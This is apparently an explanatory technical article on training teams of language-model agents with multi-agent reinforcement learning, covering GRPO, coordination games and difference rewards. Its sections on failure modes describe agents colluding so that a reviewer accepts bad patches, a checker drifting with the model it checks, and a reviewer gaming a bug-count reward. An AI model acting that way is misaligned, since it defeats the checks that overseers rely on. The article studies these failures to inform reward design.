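# Multi-agent reinforcement learning among language-model agents: coordination failures and conflicting rewards

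## What does it mean to train a planner, a coder and a reviewer with separate rewards?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Since late 2024 researchers have increasingly applied it to teams of language models in which one model breaks a task into steps, another carries them out and another checks the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts its behaviour to the feedback. A language-model agent consists of the model and a harness, the ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and passes the outputs along. Whoever trains a team of such agents can give them all one score for the joint result or give each job its own score. Agents with separate scores can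 get better at their own jobs while the team gets worse.

In a team of three agents that repairs software, the planner reads a bug report, looks through the code base and writes a plan. The coder reads the plan and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The reviewer reads both and either accepts the patch or sends it back with comments for the coder to try again. Once the reviewer accepts, hidden tests run on the repaired program, and the patch passes or fails. The agents can't see or edit these tests, so the tests serve as a ground-truth check, which compares the output against something no agent in the team can alter. Planner, coder and reviewer are roles, and the fixed order in which they act and read each other's outputs is the workflow.

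### Policy, reward and the GRPO update

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent sees to what it does. For a language model that means the weights together with the role prompt, since the same weights behave differently when the prompt asks for a review instead of a patch. A reward is a number that scores the behaviour. Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The usual objective for a language model, in the notation of *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026), is

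J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

where θ stands for the weights, x for a prompt from the training set, y for the complete output, and R for a score between 0 and 1 that arrives only when the output is finished. For the coder, x contains the bug report and the plan, y is the patch, and R might be 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail.

Most of the work on language-model teams makes the update with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that second model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. How far an output scored above or below the baseline is its advantage:

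Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the coder writes four patches for the same plan and the hidden tests score them 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. This follows the formula in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which takes the standard deviation over all four scores; dividing by three instead of four when computing the variance would give advantages of about ±0.87. The update makes the first and fourth patches more probable and the other two less so. Every token in a patch gets the patch's advantage, in good lines and bad ones alike. To keep each step small, GRPO also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities and penalises drift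 away from a reference model.

The advantage is relative to the group's average, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If only one of the four patches passes, it gets about +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases. When nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow. If all four patches fail, every advantage is zero and the coder learns nothing from that plan.

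The result changes if the coder is instead rewarded when the reviewer accepts a patch. If the reviewer accepts the two broken patches and rejects the two that work, the same four patches score 0, 1, 1, 0 and their advantages become −1, +1, +1, −1. GRPO uses only the scores, regardless of what they measure, so the same algorithm now pushes the coder towards patches that fail the hidden tests.

### One game, several rewards

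The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a single learner. As Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, other agents can only be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. That does not fit a reviewer whose coder is also learning, because the patches it judges change as the coder learns. A Markov game allows for several learners. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent i also has its own reward function Rᵢ, which depends on the state and all the agents' actions, and tries to maximise its own expected reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

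Littman then studied only games between two agents with exactly opposed goals, and noted that this leaves out cooperation. But the paper also observes that in many Markov games no policy is best regardless of what the other agents do, and this applies to teams too. For example, whether a planner should write a three-line plan depends on how the coder handles such plans.

*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to teams of language-model agents. The agents act one after another within a turn, and each complete output (a plan, a patch, a review) counts as a single action. Each agent observes a summary of the environment and the history so far, and receives its own reward between 0 and 1.

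When agents act on partial views and their rewards may differ, the model is a partially observable stochastic game. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, as the special case in which all agents receive the same reward, R¹ = R² = … = Rᴺ. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treats the Dec-POMDP as the basic model of the cooperative problem. The repair team is a Dec-POMDP as long as the planner, coder and reviewer are all rewarded only for the hidden-test result. If the reviewer also receives a bonus for each bug it finds, the rewards differ and the team is no longer a Dec-POMDP.

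Finding the best joint policy is hard even when the agents share a reward. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem over a finite number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents. No polynomial-time algorithm can exist, and in the worst case an exact solution probably takes doubly exponential time. A count along the lines Amato gives shows how quickly the number of policies grows. With two possible actions, two possible observations and three steps, an agent can face 7 different histories and so has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. Three such agents have about 2.1 million joint policies. With a fourth step they have about 35 trillion, and a language model can write vastly more than two different outputs.

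This result is about exact optima. In practice, training starts from a language model that already writes passable code and improves it in small steps, without listing policies. Amato notes that any single-agent method can do this for a team if each agent learns separately, and plain GRPO is one such method. But GRPO compares outputs to the same prompt, and a reviewer's prompt contains a different patch in every run, which is why several multi-agent versions of GRPO exist.

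### Whose weights, and whose score

"Training the roles separately" can mean giving them separate weights or separate rewards, and people often confuse the two. With a shared policy, every role uses the same weights but a different prompt. With separate policies, each role has its own weights, or its own adapter (a small set of extra weights), and learns only from its own data. A team reward is one score for the joint result, given to every agent, while a role reward is computed for one role alone, such as the number of bugs the reviewer found. Either choice about weights can be combined with either kind of reward.

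Sharing one model among the planner, coder and reviewer takes fewer resources than training three. *ExRole* (2026), which trains teams of search agents, presents roles partly as a way to divide labour without a separate model for every agent. But when the roles have different rewards, sharing lets one role's reward affect the others directly. In the shared version that Zhao and colleagues describe, the data from all roles goes into one batch for one update, so the reviewer's reward also changes the weights that the coder uses to write patches. With separate policies, the reviewer's reward affects the coder only through the reviews.

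The same study helps separate the two choices because it tests both arrangements of weights with the same reward. Each agent receives α times a team reward plus a local reward for its own part, with α set to 1. For a coder and a tester, the team reward is the share of trusted unit tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is its code's pass rate, and the tester's is the rate at which a trusted reference program passes the tester's tests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that which arrangement of weights works better depends on the task.

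*EnvACE* (2026) uses a team reward. One model both acts and rehearses, and every output receives the score of the whole run. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains two learners, one of which writes code, from the same task result, but keeps their token histories and value estimates separate. In one comparison the code writer stays frozen, which suggests that it has its own weights.

| | Team reward | Role rewards |
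|---|---|---|
| Shared policy | *EnvACE*: one model acts and rehearses, and all its outputs in a run get the run's score | Zhao and colleagues, shared version: one model codes and tests, with a local score for each job on top of the team's |
| Separate policies | *JoMoHa*: two learners, one task result | Zhao and colleagues, specialised version: coder and tester have their own weights and their own local scores |

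Roles have separate rewards only if each role's update uses its own reward, so scoring every role is not enough. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), a multi-role system for tasks with images and tools, defines reward components for the desired behaviour of every role, but adds them up before computing any advantage. The whole run shares the result, which makes it a team reward. The paper contrasts this with crediting only the role that seems responsible, such as an inspector that rejects a correct answer, and objects that doing so would change what the training optimises.

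### Three ways for the team to go wrong

The hidden tests can fail for quite different reasons, and one has to look at the rewards to tell them apart.

A coordination failure occurs when agents whose rewards agree still reach a poor joint result. Suppose the planner, coder and reviewer all receive the hidden-test result as their reward. Early in training the coder makes little use of the plans, so the planner learns to write one-line plans, and the coder then has no reason to start reading them. All three agents would earn more reward if the planner wrote detailed plans and the coder followed them, but neither the planner nor the coder gains by changing alone.

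In cross-purpose optimisation, an agent learns to increase its own reward in ways that lower another agent's reward or worsen the team's result. For example, a reviewer rewarded for every bug it reports can get more reward by reporting bugs in correct patches, which leads the coder to break working code while trying to fix it. A role's reward avoids this conflict if it rises exactly when a change in that agent's behaviour helps the team, with the other agents' behaviour held fixed.

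Collusion occurs when agents jointly obtain reward in a way that defeats the check one was meant to make on the other. If the coder earns a point for each accepted patch and the reviewer earns a point for each case it closes, both do best when the reviewer accepts everything. Training each agent on its own reward can produce this behaviour without secret messages or any intent to collude. Collusion overlaps with cross-purpose optimisation because it also worsens the team's result, in this case by letting bad patches through. Unlike in cross-purpose optimisation, neither agent loses reward, so their training does not discourage the behaviour.

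Zhang (2026) describes similar failures in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of the field up to May 2026. In free-riding, an agent contributes almost nothing and still collects the full team reward. In padding, agents write longer messages because a judge scores the messages. A third failure, which the survey calls verifier collusion, develops more slowly than the bargain between coder and reviewer described above. If the checker is a language model from the same family as the model it checks, the two can drift together until the checker's score carries no information. Zhang found mostly ways to detect this and few to prevent it. One method in the survey trains its critic against the type-checker of Lean, a formal proof language, so the judgement doesn't depend on another language model.

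### From prompted teams to trained ones

Until about 2024, most teams of this kind relied on prompts alone. Zhao and colleagues cite two widely used frameworks, AutoGen and MetaGPT, as typical examples, in which one model gets a different prompt for each role and its weights don't change. A reviewer set up this way may review badly, but conflicting rewards can't be the reason, because the agents are given rewards only when they are trained.

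Researchers took up this kind of training quickly. Nearly all the work on Zhang's timeline, which runs from the end of 2024 to the spring of 2026, falls within eighteen months. Some early gains were large, which is part of the attraction. Zhao and colleagues report 96.0 to 99.5% accuracy on long planning tasks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 14.0 to 47.0% for reinforcement learning on a single agent. The average gain on coding, the task closest to the repair team's, was much smaller, at 3.87 to 7.62%.

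Zhang's survey includes orchestrators that hand out work to sub-agents, systems that hold debates, swarms of near-identical agents running in parallel, and planner–executor–critic teams, the type the repair team belongs to. Rewards can attach to the team's outcome, an individual agent, a role, single steps, tool calls, a judge's verdict on a message, or the orchestrator's decisions about splitting up the work. A hybrid reward combines several of these. Of the 51 entries with a reward label, 15 are hybrids, 10 use a shared reward and only 3 use a purely role-specific one. Zhang alone picked the entries and assigned the labels by hand, so these figures do not measure how common each design is, but they suggest that "separate rewards" usually means a role's own score mixed with the team's, as in the coder–tester case. In the hybrids Zhang reviewed, people set the weights by hand.

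Much less is public about how companies train their systems. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the only industrial system in the survey whose developer explicitly discloses training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The orchestrator is rewarded for success on the task, for real speed-up from parallel work, and for sub-agents that complete their work. The weights on the last two terms fall to zero during training, leaving only task success. Zhang accepts this as the company's own report, but notes that it lacks the detail on data and optimiser needed to reproduce it. Public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe parallel agents, sub-agents and harnesses, but do not disclose whether coordination between agents was ever a target of reinforcement learning.

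## Why can agents fail to coordinate even when they share one reward?

A team reward removes any conflict between the planner, the coder and the reviewer, because whatever raises one agent's reward raises everyone's. The agents still have to find actions that fit together, and each learns from scores that also depend on what the others do. A good action gets a bad score if the partner does the wrong thing. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, used a small table of rewards to show how two learners with identical interests can end up well short of the best result. Researchers still use that table, known as the climbing game, to test new methods.

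### The climbing game

Suppose the repair needs a new function. The planner decides how the rest of the program will call it, while the coder writes it at the same time without seeing the planner's choice. Each picks one of three interfaces, here called streaming, batch and plain. The interfaces are an illustration, but the rewards are the ones in the climbing game, and both agents receive the same number:

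| Coder's choice | Planner: streaming | Planner: batch | Planner: plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Batch | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The program is best when both sides use streaming, but combining streaming on one side with batch on the other corrupts data. The plain interface never does serious harm.

Claus and Boutilier first consider independent learners, which ignore the partner altogether. Each agent keeps one estimate Q(a) for each of its own actions. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it makes the update

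Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one new result moves the estimate. The agent then picks its next action with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T). The temperature T starts at 10,000, which makes the choices almost uniformly random, and then falls, so that the agent increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate.

If the planner chooses at random, the coder earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 with streaming, −5.7 with batch and 1.7 with plain. If the coder chooses at random, the planner's averages for the same options are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore settle on plain at first, and the pair earns 5.

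The agents don't stay there. While the planner uses plain, the coder finds that batch earns 6, and once the coder uses batch, the planner finds that batch earns 7. Both then stay with batch because switching alone would lower the reward. The pair would get 0 if only the coder returned to plain, 6 if only the planner did, and −30 if either tried streaming alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Streaming on both sides is also a Nash equilibrium and earns 11, but both agents would have to switch together to reach it. If the planner chooses streaming with probability p and batch otherwise, the coder does better with streaming than with batch only when p is above 37/78, or about 47%.

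Better information about the partner doesn't solve this. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe the partner's actions and estimate a value for every combination of actions. These agents performed only slightly better, because they still chose the best reply to what the partner had usually done. Claus and Boutilier prove that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if the learning rate and the amount of exploration shrink in the right way, but the proof doesn't determine which one. A joint-action learner can keep earning 7 even when its own table includes the combination worth 11.

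### What gets in the way

Some games have several equally good solutions. In the simplest game Claus and Boutilier studied, two agents each get 10 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. If the partner chooses at random, either action earns 5 on average, so neither agent has a reason to prefer one. The learners still coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two matching choices in about half of 100 trials. The problem is mild for a pair that trains together, but worse for agents that have never met.

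Coordination also gets harder when a mismatch is penalized. In the same authors' penalty game, each agent has three actions. Two of them earn 10 if both agents choose the same one, but a penalty k if each agent chooses a different one of the two. The third action earns 2 if both agents choose it and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who chooses at random, the third action has the highest average reward whenever k is below −8. With k at −100, the learners almost always ended up earning 2, and they reached 10 more often as k approached zero.

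A bias called relative overgeneralisation explains both this result and the first move in the climbing game. An agent prefers an action because it does better on average across the partner's possible actions, although another action would do better if the partner's action matched it. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two agents get a reward of 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it more than two-fifths of the time. Agents that start by choosing evenly among three actions choose A one-third of the time, so both learn to avoid it. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes the whole path in the climbing game, from the safe action to the second-best equilibrium, to this kind of averaging.

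The update that most language-model teams use also works with averages. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts GRPO to teams and calls the result MAGRPO. Each sample in a group is a joint output, and every agent's update uses the same advantage, which is not divided by the standard deviation. If both agents choose at random in the climbing game, the average reward over all nine cells is −3.4, and the coder's average advantage is −2.9 for streaming, −2.2 for batch and +5.1 for plain. The first updates therefore push the coder towards plain, as in Q-learning. This fits the wider evidence on policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically that relative overgeneralisation can trap these methods in continuous games, and *CURO* (Shi and Liu, 2022) reports it in experiments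 with both value-based and policy-gradient methods.

Non-stationarity means that an agent's learning problem changes as its partners learn. Batch is worth −7.7 to the planner while the coder acts at random and 7 once the coder has settled on batch, even though the task is the same. Estimates built from early experience become outdated, and the guarantee that single-agent Q-learning converges no longer applies. Long experience can even slow an agent's adjustment, because it takes a lot of contrary evidence to outweigh. Claus and Boutilier mention that their joint-action learners did better in early experiments when they based their estimates only on recent play.

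One agent's exploration can also distort the other's data. Suppose both agents use plain, and the coder could improve by switching to batch. If the planner explores with probability ε, split equally between streaming and batch, the coder's average reward is 6 − 17.5ε for batch and 5 − 5ε for plain. Batch therefore looks better only if the planner explores less than 8% of the time. The planner's next step, from plain to batch, looks better only if the coder explores less than about 5% of the time. Exploring less makes these improvements easier to detect, but the agents then take longer to try them.

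### Learning less from bad results

One family of remedies makes an agent discount low rewards, because they may be the partner's fault. Hysteretic learning does this with two learning rates. When a result is better than the current estimate, the agent updates at the rate α, and when it is worse, at a smaller rate β:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) if r ≥ Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β(r − Q(a)) if r < Q(a)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, if the coder's estimate for streaming starts at 0, a reward of −30 lowers it to −0.3 and a subsequent reward of 11 raises it to 0.83. With a single rate of 0.1, the same two rewards would leave it at −1.6. Against a planner that keeps choosing at random, the upward and downward updates balance when the coder's estimates are about 6.7 for streaming, 4.8 for batch and 4.2 for plain. The planner's corresponding estimates are about 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4. Both agents now rank streaming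 first, and they get 11 once both act on that ranking.

Lenient learning ignores many low rewards early in training. In one version, the agent tries an action several times and learns only from the best result. If the coder is paired with a planner that chooses at random and keeps the best of five tries for each action, the kept rewards average 9.4 for streaming, 6.7 for batch and 4.3 for plain. The agent learns from a larger share of its results later in training, when the partner has settled into a habit and a low reward more likely means that the action is bad.

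Discounting bad results can mislead agents when rewards vary for other reasons. If the tests are flaky and sometimes pass a broken patch, a lenient coder will overrate that patch, because it can't tell whether the tests passed by luck or because the planner helped. Optimism can also fail when there are several good solutions. In the penalty game with k = −10, Claus and Boutilier tried agents that valued each action as if the partner would always match it. Both of the 10-point actions then looked equally good, and the agents kept mismatching. When Claus and Boutilier weighted that optimistic value by how likely the partner was to match, the pair reached a best equilibrium every time. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

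Later methods apply the idea to neural networks. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) adds an optimistic update to multi-agent PPO, which then finds the best outcome of the climbing game. Its average return over repeated rounds was 275, compared with 175, 175 and 150 for the other methods. The ratio of 275 to 175 is 11 to 7, which suggests that the two methods with returns of 175 stopped at the same equilibrium as the learners of 1998. Shi and Liu instead alter the reward at first, so their agents train on easier versions of the task and then transfer what they learned to the real one. In the interface example, that could mean starting with a penalty of −3 for corrupted data instead of −30.

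### Centralised training with decentralised execution

A second family gives the training procedure information that the agents won't have later. This is centralised training with decentralised execution, usually shortened to CTDE. In a common form, each agent writes its output from its own prompt, and a separate model, the critic, takes in the histories of all the agents and predicts how much team reward is still to come. After turn t the trainer computes

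δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

where rₜ is the team reward, V the critic's prediction, h the joint history and γ a discount on later reward. If δ is positive, every agent's output in that turn becomes more probable, and if it is negative, less so. After training the critic is discarded, and each agent works from its own prompt alone. Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, describe what this looks like for planners, coders and reviewers. During training the critic reads the full transcript and the tool logs, while in use each role gets only its part of the work and a short summary of the rest.

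*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a critic with access to both agents' choices doesn't solve the climbing game. In that game, it gives the same policy gradient in expectation as separate critics. The central critic can learn that streaming on both sides is worth 11, but the coder has to choose without access to the planner's choice, so the coder's update still averages over everything the planner does. MAGRPO has the same limitation for the same reason. Its baseline is shared, but Amato points out that its update is an older decentralised policy gradient with a group average added.

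A central critic helps with non-stationarity and noisy estimates. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models by comparing one central critic with separate critics and with MAGRPO, all using a joint reward. When two 1.7-billion-parameter models summarised posts, the central critic scored 95.2, the separate critics 95.4 and MAGRPO 93.5. In the coding task, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function and a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the main function, over two turns. The central critic reached a pass rate of 75.2%, MAGRPO 74.3% and the separate critics 59.1%. The separate critics kept oscillating late in training, which the paper attributes to sparse rewards, since one wrong token can break a program and make the reward drop abruptly.

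MAGRPO needed about 5,000 steps to settle on the coding task, compared with about 2,000 for the central critic. The difference in computation grows quickly on longer tasks, because MAGRPO has to sample a fresh group after every possible history. By the paper's formula, two agents with four samples per turn and four turns need 680 model calls per episode. With two samples per turn, the setting used for the paper's four-turn building tasks in Minecraft, they need 60, but the estimates are noisier. On one of these tasks, the central critic scored 68.5 for matching the target structure, MAGRPO 50.6 and the separate critics 44.6.

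### Independent learning often works anyway

Many cooperative tasks are easier than the climbing game. In 2020, de Witt and colleagues reported that independent PPO, in which each agent has its own value estimate and treats its partners as part of the environment, was competitive with centrally trained methods in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small battles fought for a shared reward. A year later, Yu and colleagues found that PPO, mostly with a central critic, performed similarly well on several cooperative benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues conclude from this work that PPO can compete in cooperative games when researchers control the training pipeline and the baselines, but they caution that reported gains in this field vary a lot with implementation details.

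These results are compatible with the failures Shi and Liu found. In the penalty game, the outcome depends strongly on the penalty for a mismatch, and in many tasks an agent loses little by trying something new while its partner carries on as before. For a software team, the harm probably depends on the kind of change. If the coder gives a variable a name that wasn't in the plan, nothing breaks, but if the two agents use different data formats, every test may fail. Good average results on a benchmark are weak evidence that a team avoids the second kind of mismatch.

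### What changes with language models

The agents in the climbing game start at random, choose simultaneously and can't communicate, but none of this holds for a typical team of language models. In the repair team's normal workflow, the coder reads the plan before writing any code. If the coder always follows the plan, the planner only has to compare rewards of 11, 7 and 5, so it picks streaming. Suppose instead that the coder follows the plan with probability q and otherwise writes the plain interface. On average, a streaming plan earns 11q, a batch plan 7q and a plain one 5, so the planner learns to ask for streaming only if q is above 5/11, or about 45%. A network trained from scratch would start far below that, but a pretrained model already follows most written instructions, so it will often start above it.

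Seeing a partner's text helps less when both agents revise at once. The two studies by Liu, Chen and colleagues measured this with small coding models, a helper and a main coder. The 2025 figures are the share of tests passed and the 2026 figures are average pass rates, so only comparisons within a column are safe:

| How the pair worked | Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
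| Untrained, no communication | 40.1% | 50.0% |
| Untrained, main coder reads the helper's code | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Untrained, one round of discussion | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| Trained together with MAGRPO | 71.2% | 74.3% |

Without communication, the main coder often wrote code based on wrong assumptions about what the helper function did. Reading the helper's code first partly fixed this. Discussion helped little in the first study and did a lot of harm in the second. According to the 2025 paper, this is because each agent adapts to the other's last answer. If the planner has written for streaming and the coder for batch, both may switch and still disagree. The MAGRPO pairs did best. In the 2025 study they did so in a single turn without communicating, while the 2026 pair had a second turn with feedback on its code, which accounts for some of its score. The models are also small by current standards,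 and one round of discussion is a weak test of what larger ones could work out by talking.

In the 2025 study, the main coder usually learned to be cautious, either writing fallback code or adding finishing touches to the helper's function. It could also have acted as a coordinator that hands real subtasks to the helper, which was efficient but more prone to errors. Fallback code works even if the helper's function is broken, so this looks a lot like relative overgeneralisation. The study doesn't use that term, and it attributes the caution to a shortage of training examples that reward cooperation.

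Pretraining also gives agents shared habits, which can settle the choice between equally good conventions. People who can't communicate often coordinate by picking whatever stands out, such as the only option of its kind or the one in the middle. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it formally as the equilibrium with the highest salience. But two copies of the same model can still choose different conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that coordination got worse when both copies played the same game in different roles. Each agent tended to justify its own convention as the one natural choice, and pairs frequently failed to agree even on how to order the options. The agents also knew of a safe strategy, revealing information for a small penalty, but avoided it because of the penalty.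 They had not trained together, so the result concerns their initial habits rather than the effects of joint training.

A shared habit can also lead agents to the worse equilibrium. If pretraining makes both agents favour batch, they start at the equilibrium worth 7, and ordinary updates will keep them there. Liu and colleagues set MAGRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model to zero so that the agents could move further from such habits, but the agents still have to try the better combination together.

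Non-stationarity carries over to language-model agents almost unchanged. *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that has to write subgoals for an executor whose abilities keep changing, while the executor learns to follow plans whose quality keeps shifting. HiMAC therefore trains the two in alternating phases. In one phase, only the planner's outputs drive the update, and the executor carries out each plan so that it can be scored. In the next, the trainer fixes the plan that scored best and updates the executor on it. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) similarly alternates between a planner and an executor, freezing each while the other learns. In HiMAC both roles share the same weights, so an update to the planner can still change how the executor behaves, and the partner is only approximately fixed. HiMAC scored 83.4% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, compared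 with 67.4% for the strongest reinforcement-learning baseline, but this compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of alternating.

Updating the planner and coder in turns would not get them to streaming either. If both start on plain, the coder switches to batch on its turn, and the planner then does the same. From then on, each agent's best reply to its frozen partner is batch, so their shared reward stays at 7.

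## When do separate rewards serve the team's goal, and when do they diverge?

A team reward keeps the agents' interests identical, but it carries little information about any one agent's work. A role reward, such as a point for every faulty patch the reviewer blocks, depends much more on the reviewer's own work, so the reviewer can learn from fewer runs. But the reviewer may also be able to earn points in ways that make the team's result worse. This depends partly on the other agents, so a role reward that works early in training can stop working as the coder improves.

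### A strict reviewer and a moderate one

Suppose that shipping a correct patch is worth +1 to the team, shipping a faulty one −1, and blocking a patch 0. A strict reviewer blocks 90% of faulty patches but also 30% of correct ones. A moderate reviewer blocks 60% of faulty patches and 5% of correct ones. These figures are only an illustration. If a share p of the coder's patches is correct, the team's average result per patch is

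Strict: 0.70p − 0.10(1 − p) = 0.80p − 0.10

Moderate: 0.95p − 0.40(1 − p) = 1.35p − 0.40

| Correct patches | Team result, strict | Team result, moderate | Team result, no reviewer | Bugs caught per patch, strict | Bugs caught per patch, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.005 | −0.40 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The team does better with the strict reviewer when the coder is weak, and with the moderate reviewer when the coder is good. It does equally well with either at p = 0.30/0.55, or about 55%. But the strict reviewer always catches 50% more bugs than the moderate one, so rewarding the reviewer for bugs caught pushes it towards strictness however good the coder is.

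When fewer than 55% of the patches are correct, the strictness that earns the reviewer more reward also helps the team. Above that level, it still raises the reviewer's reward but worsens the team's result. Above 75%, a strict reviewer is worse for the team than no reviewer. This can happen without any change to the reviewer's reward, because the share of correct patches rises as the coder improves. Rewards for verdicts in peer review can have a similar threshold.

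### Aligned role rewards and the difference reward

Let G be the team's result, zᵢ the action of agent i, and z₋ᵢ the actions of all the others. A role reward gᵢ is aligned if, for any two actions a and b and for every z₋ᵢ,

gᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) > gᵢ(b, z₋ᵢ) exactly when G(a, z₋ᵢ) > G(b, z₋ᵢ)

Wolpert and Tumer called this property factoredness. According to *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), a change that raises an agent's private reward in a factored system can't lower the result for the whole. This must hold for every z₋ᵢ. Counting bugs ranks the two reviewers correctly when the coder is weak but wrongly when the coder is good, so the count isn't aligned.

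The team reward is aligned by definition. Another aligned reward is the difference reward, which subtracts the result the team would have had if agent i had taken a fixed default action cᵢ:

Dᵢ(z) = G(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ)

The proof takes two lines. For any two actions a and b,

Dᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(b, z₋ᵢ) = [G(a, z₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ)] − [G(b, z₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ)] = G(a, z₋ᵢ) − G(b, z₋ᵢ)

The two differences are equal, so they always have the same sign, and Dᵢ is aligned.

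The argument requires only that the subtracted term not depend on the agent's own action, so *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* defines a difference utility as G minus any such term. According to *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures*, the default can be any fixed value, or the trainer can subtract an average over all the actions the agent could have taken. Researchers in this area call the version with a fixed default the wonderful life utility, because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. They call the version with an average the aristocrat utility.

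If the reviewer's default is to accept every patch, blocking a faulty patch earns 0 − (−1) = +1, blocking a correct one earns 0 − 1 = −1, and accepting any patch earns 0. This reward is the bug count plus a penalty for blocking correct patches. With 80% of patches correct, the strict reviewer now averages −0.06 and the moderate one +0.08. With 30% correct, they average 0.54 and 0.405. In both cases, the gap between the reviewers matches the gap in the team's result, and their ranking still changes when 55% of patches are correct.

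The difference reward is easier to learn from than the team reward because it contains less noise. Suppose ten reviewers each handle one patch for the same release, and everyone receives the release's total score. If each patch is equally likely to add or subtract a point, the other nine patches add a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, while the reviewer's own decision changes the total by 1. The difference reward subtracts those nine results, which removes their noise. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives poor learnability as one reason team rewards often make poor personal rewards. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the wonderful life utility is usually far more learnable than the team reward, and the aristocrat utility is more learnable still but takes more work to evaluate. However, it isn't possible in general to remove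 all the noise for every agent and keep the rewards aligned.

The comparison can go wrong when agents act in sequence. Suppose the trainer computes the planner's difference reward by deleting the plan from a finished run but keeping the patch that the coder wrote from it. The hidden tests evaluate only the patch, so the result doesn't change and the planner's reward is always zero. The proof fails here because the retained patch still depends on the plan. The trainer can instead let the coder work again from a default plan, which requires another run. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* uses a less compute-intensive comparison, which resets everything the agent affected, here both the plan and the patch.

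Aligning the rewards also doesn't solve the coordination problem. If the planner has settled on batch in the climbing game and the coder's default is plain, the coder's difference reward is 7 for batch, 0 for plain and −30 for streaming. The coder therefore stays with batch, as it would under the team reward. When the rewards are aligned, the best joint result is always an equilibrium, but worse results can be equilibria too.

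### What a potential game guarantees

Monderer and Shapley's 1996 work on potential games explains why independent learners converge in some games. A potential game has a single function P of all agents' actions. When one agent alone changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as P does. Difference rewards create a potential game in which P is the team's result G.

If the agents take turns and each changes its action only when this raises its own reward, P rises with every change. A finite game has finitely many combinations of actions, so the changes must eventually stop, and they stop at a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. A coder and a tester with exactly opposed rewards can keep reacting to each other indefinitely.

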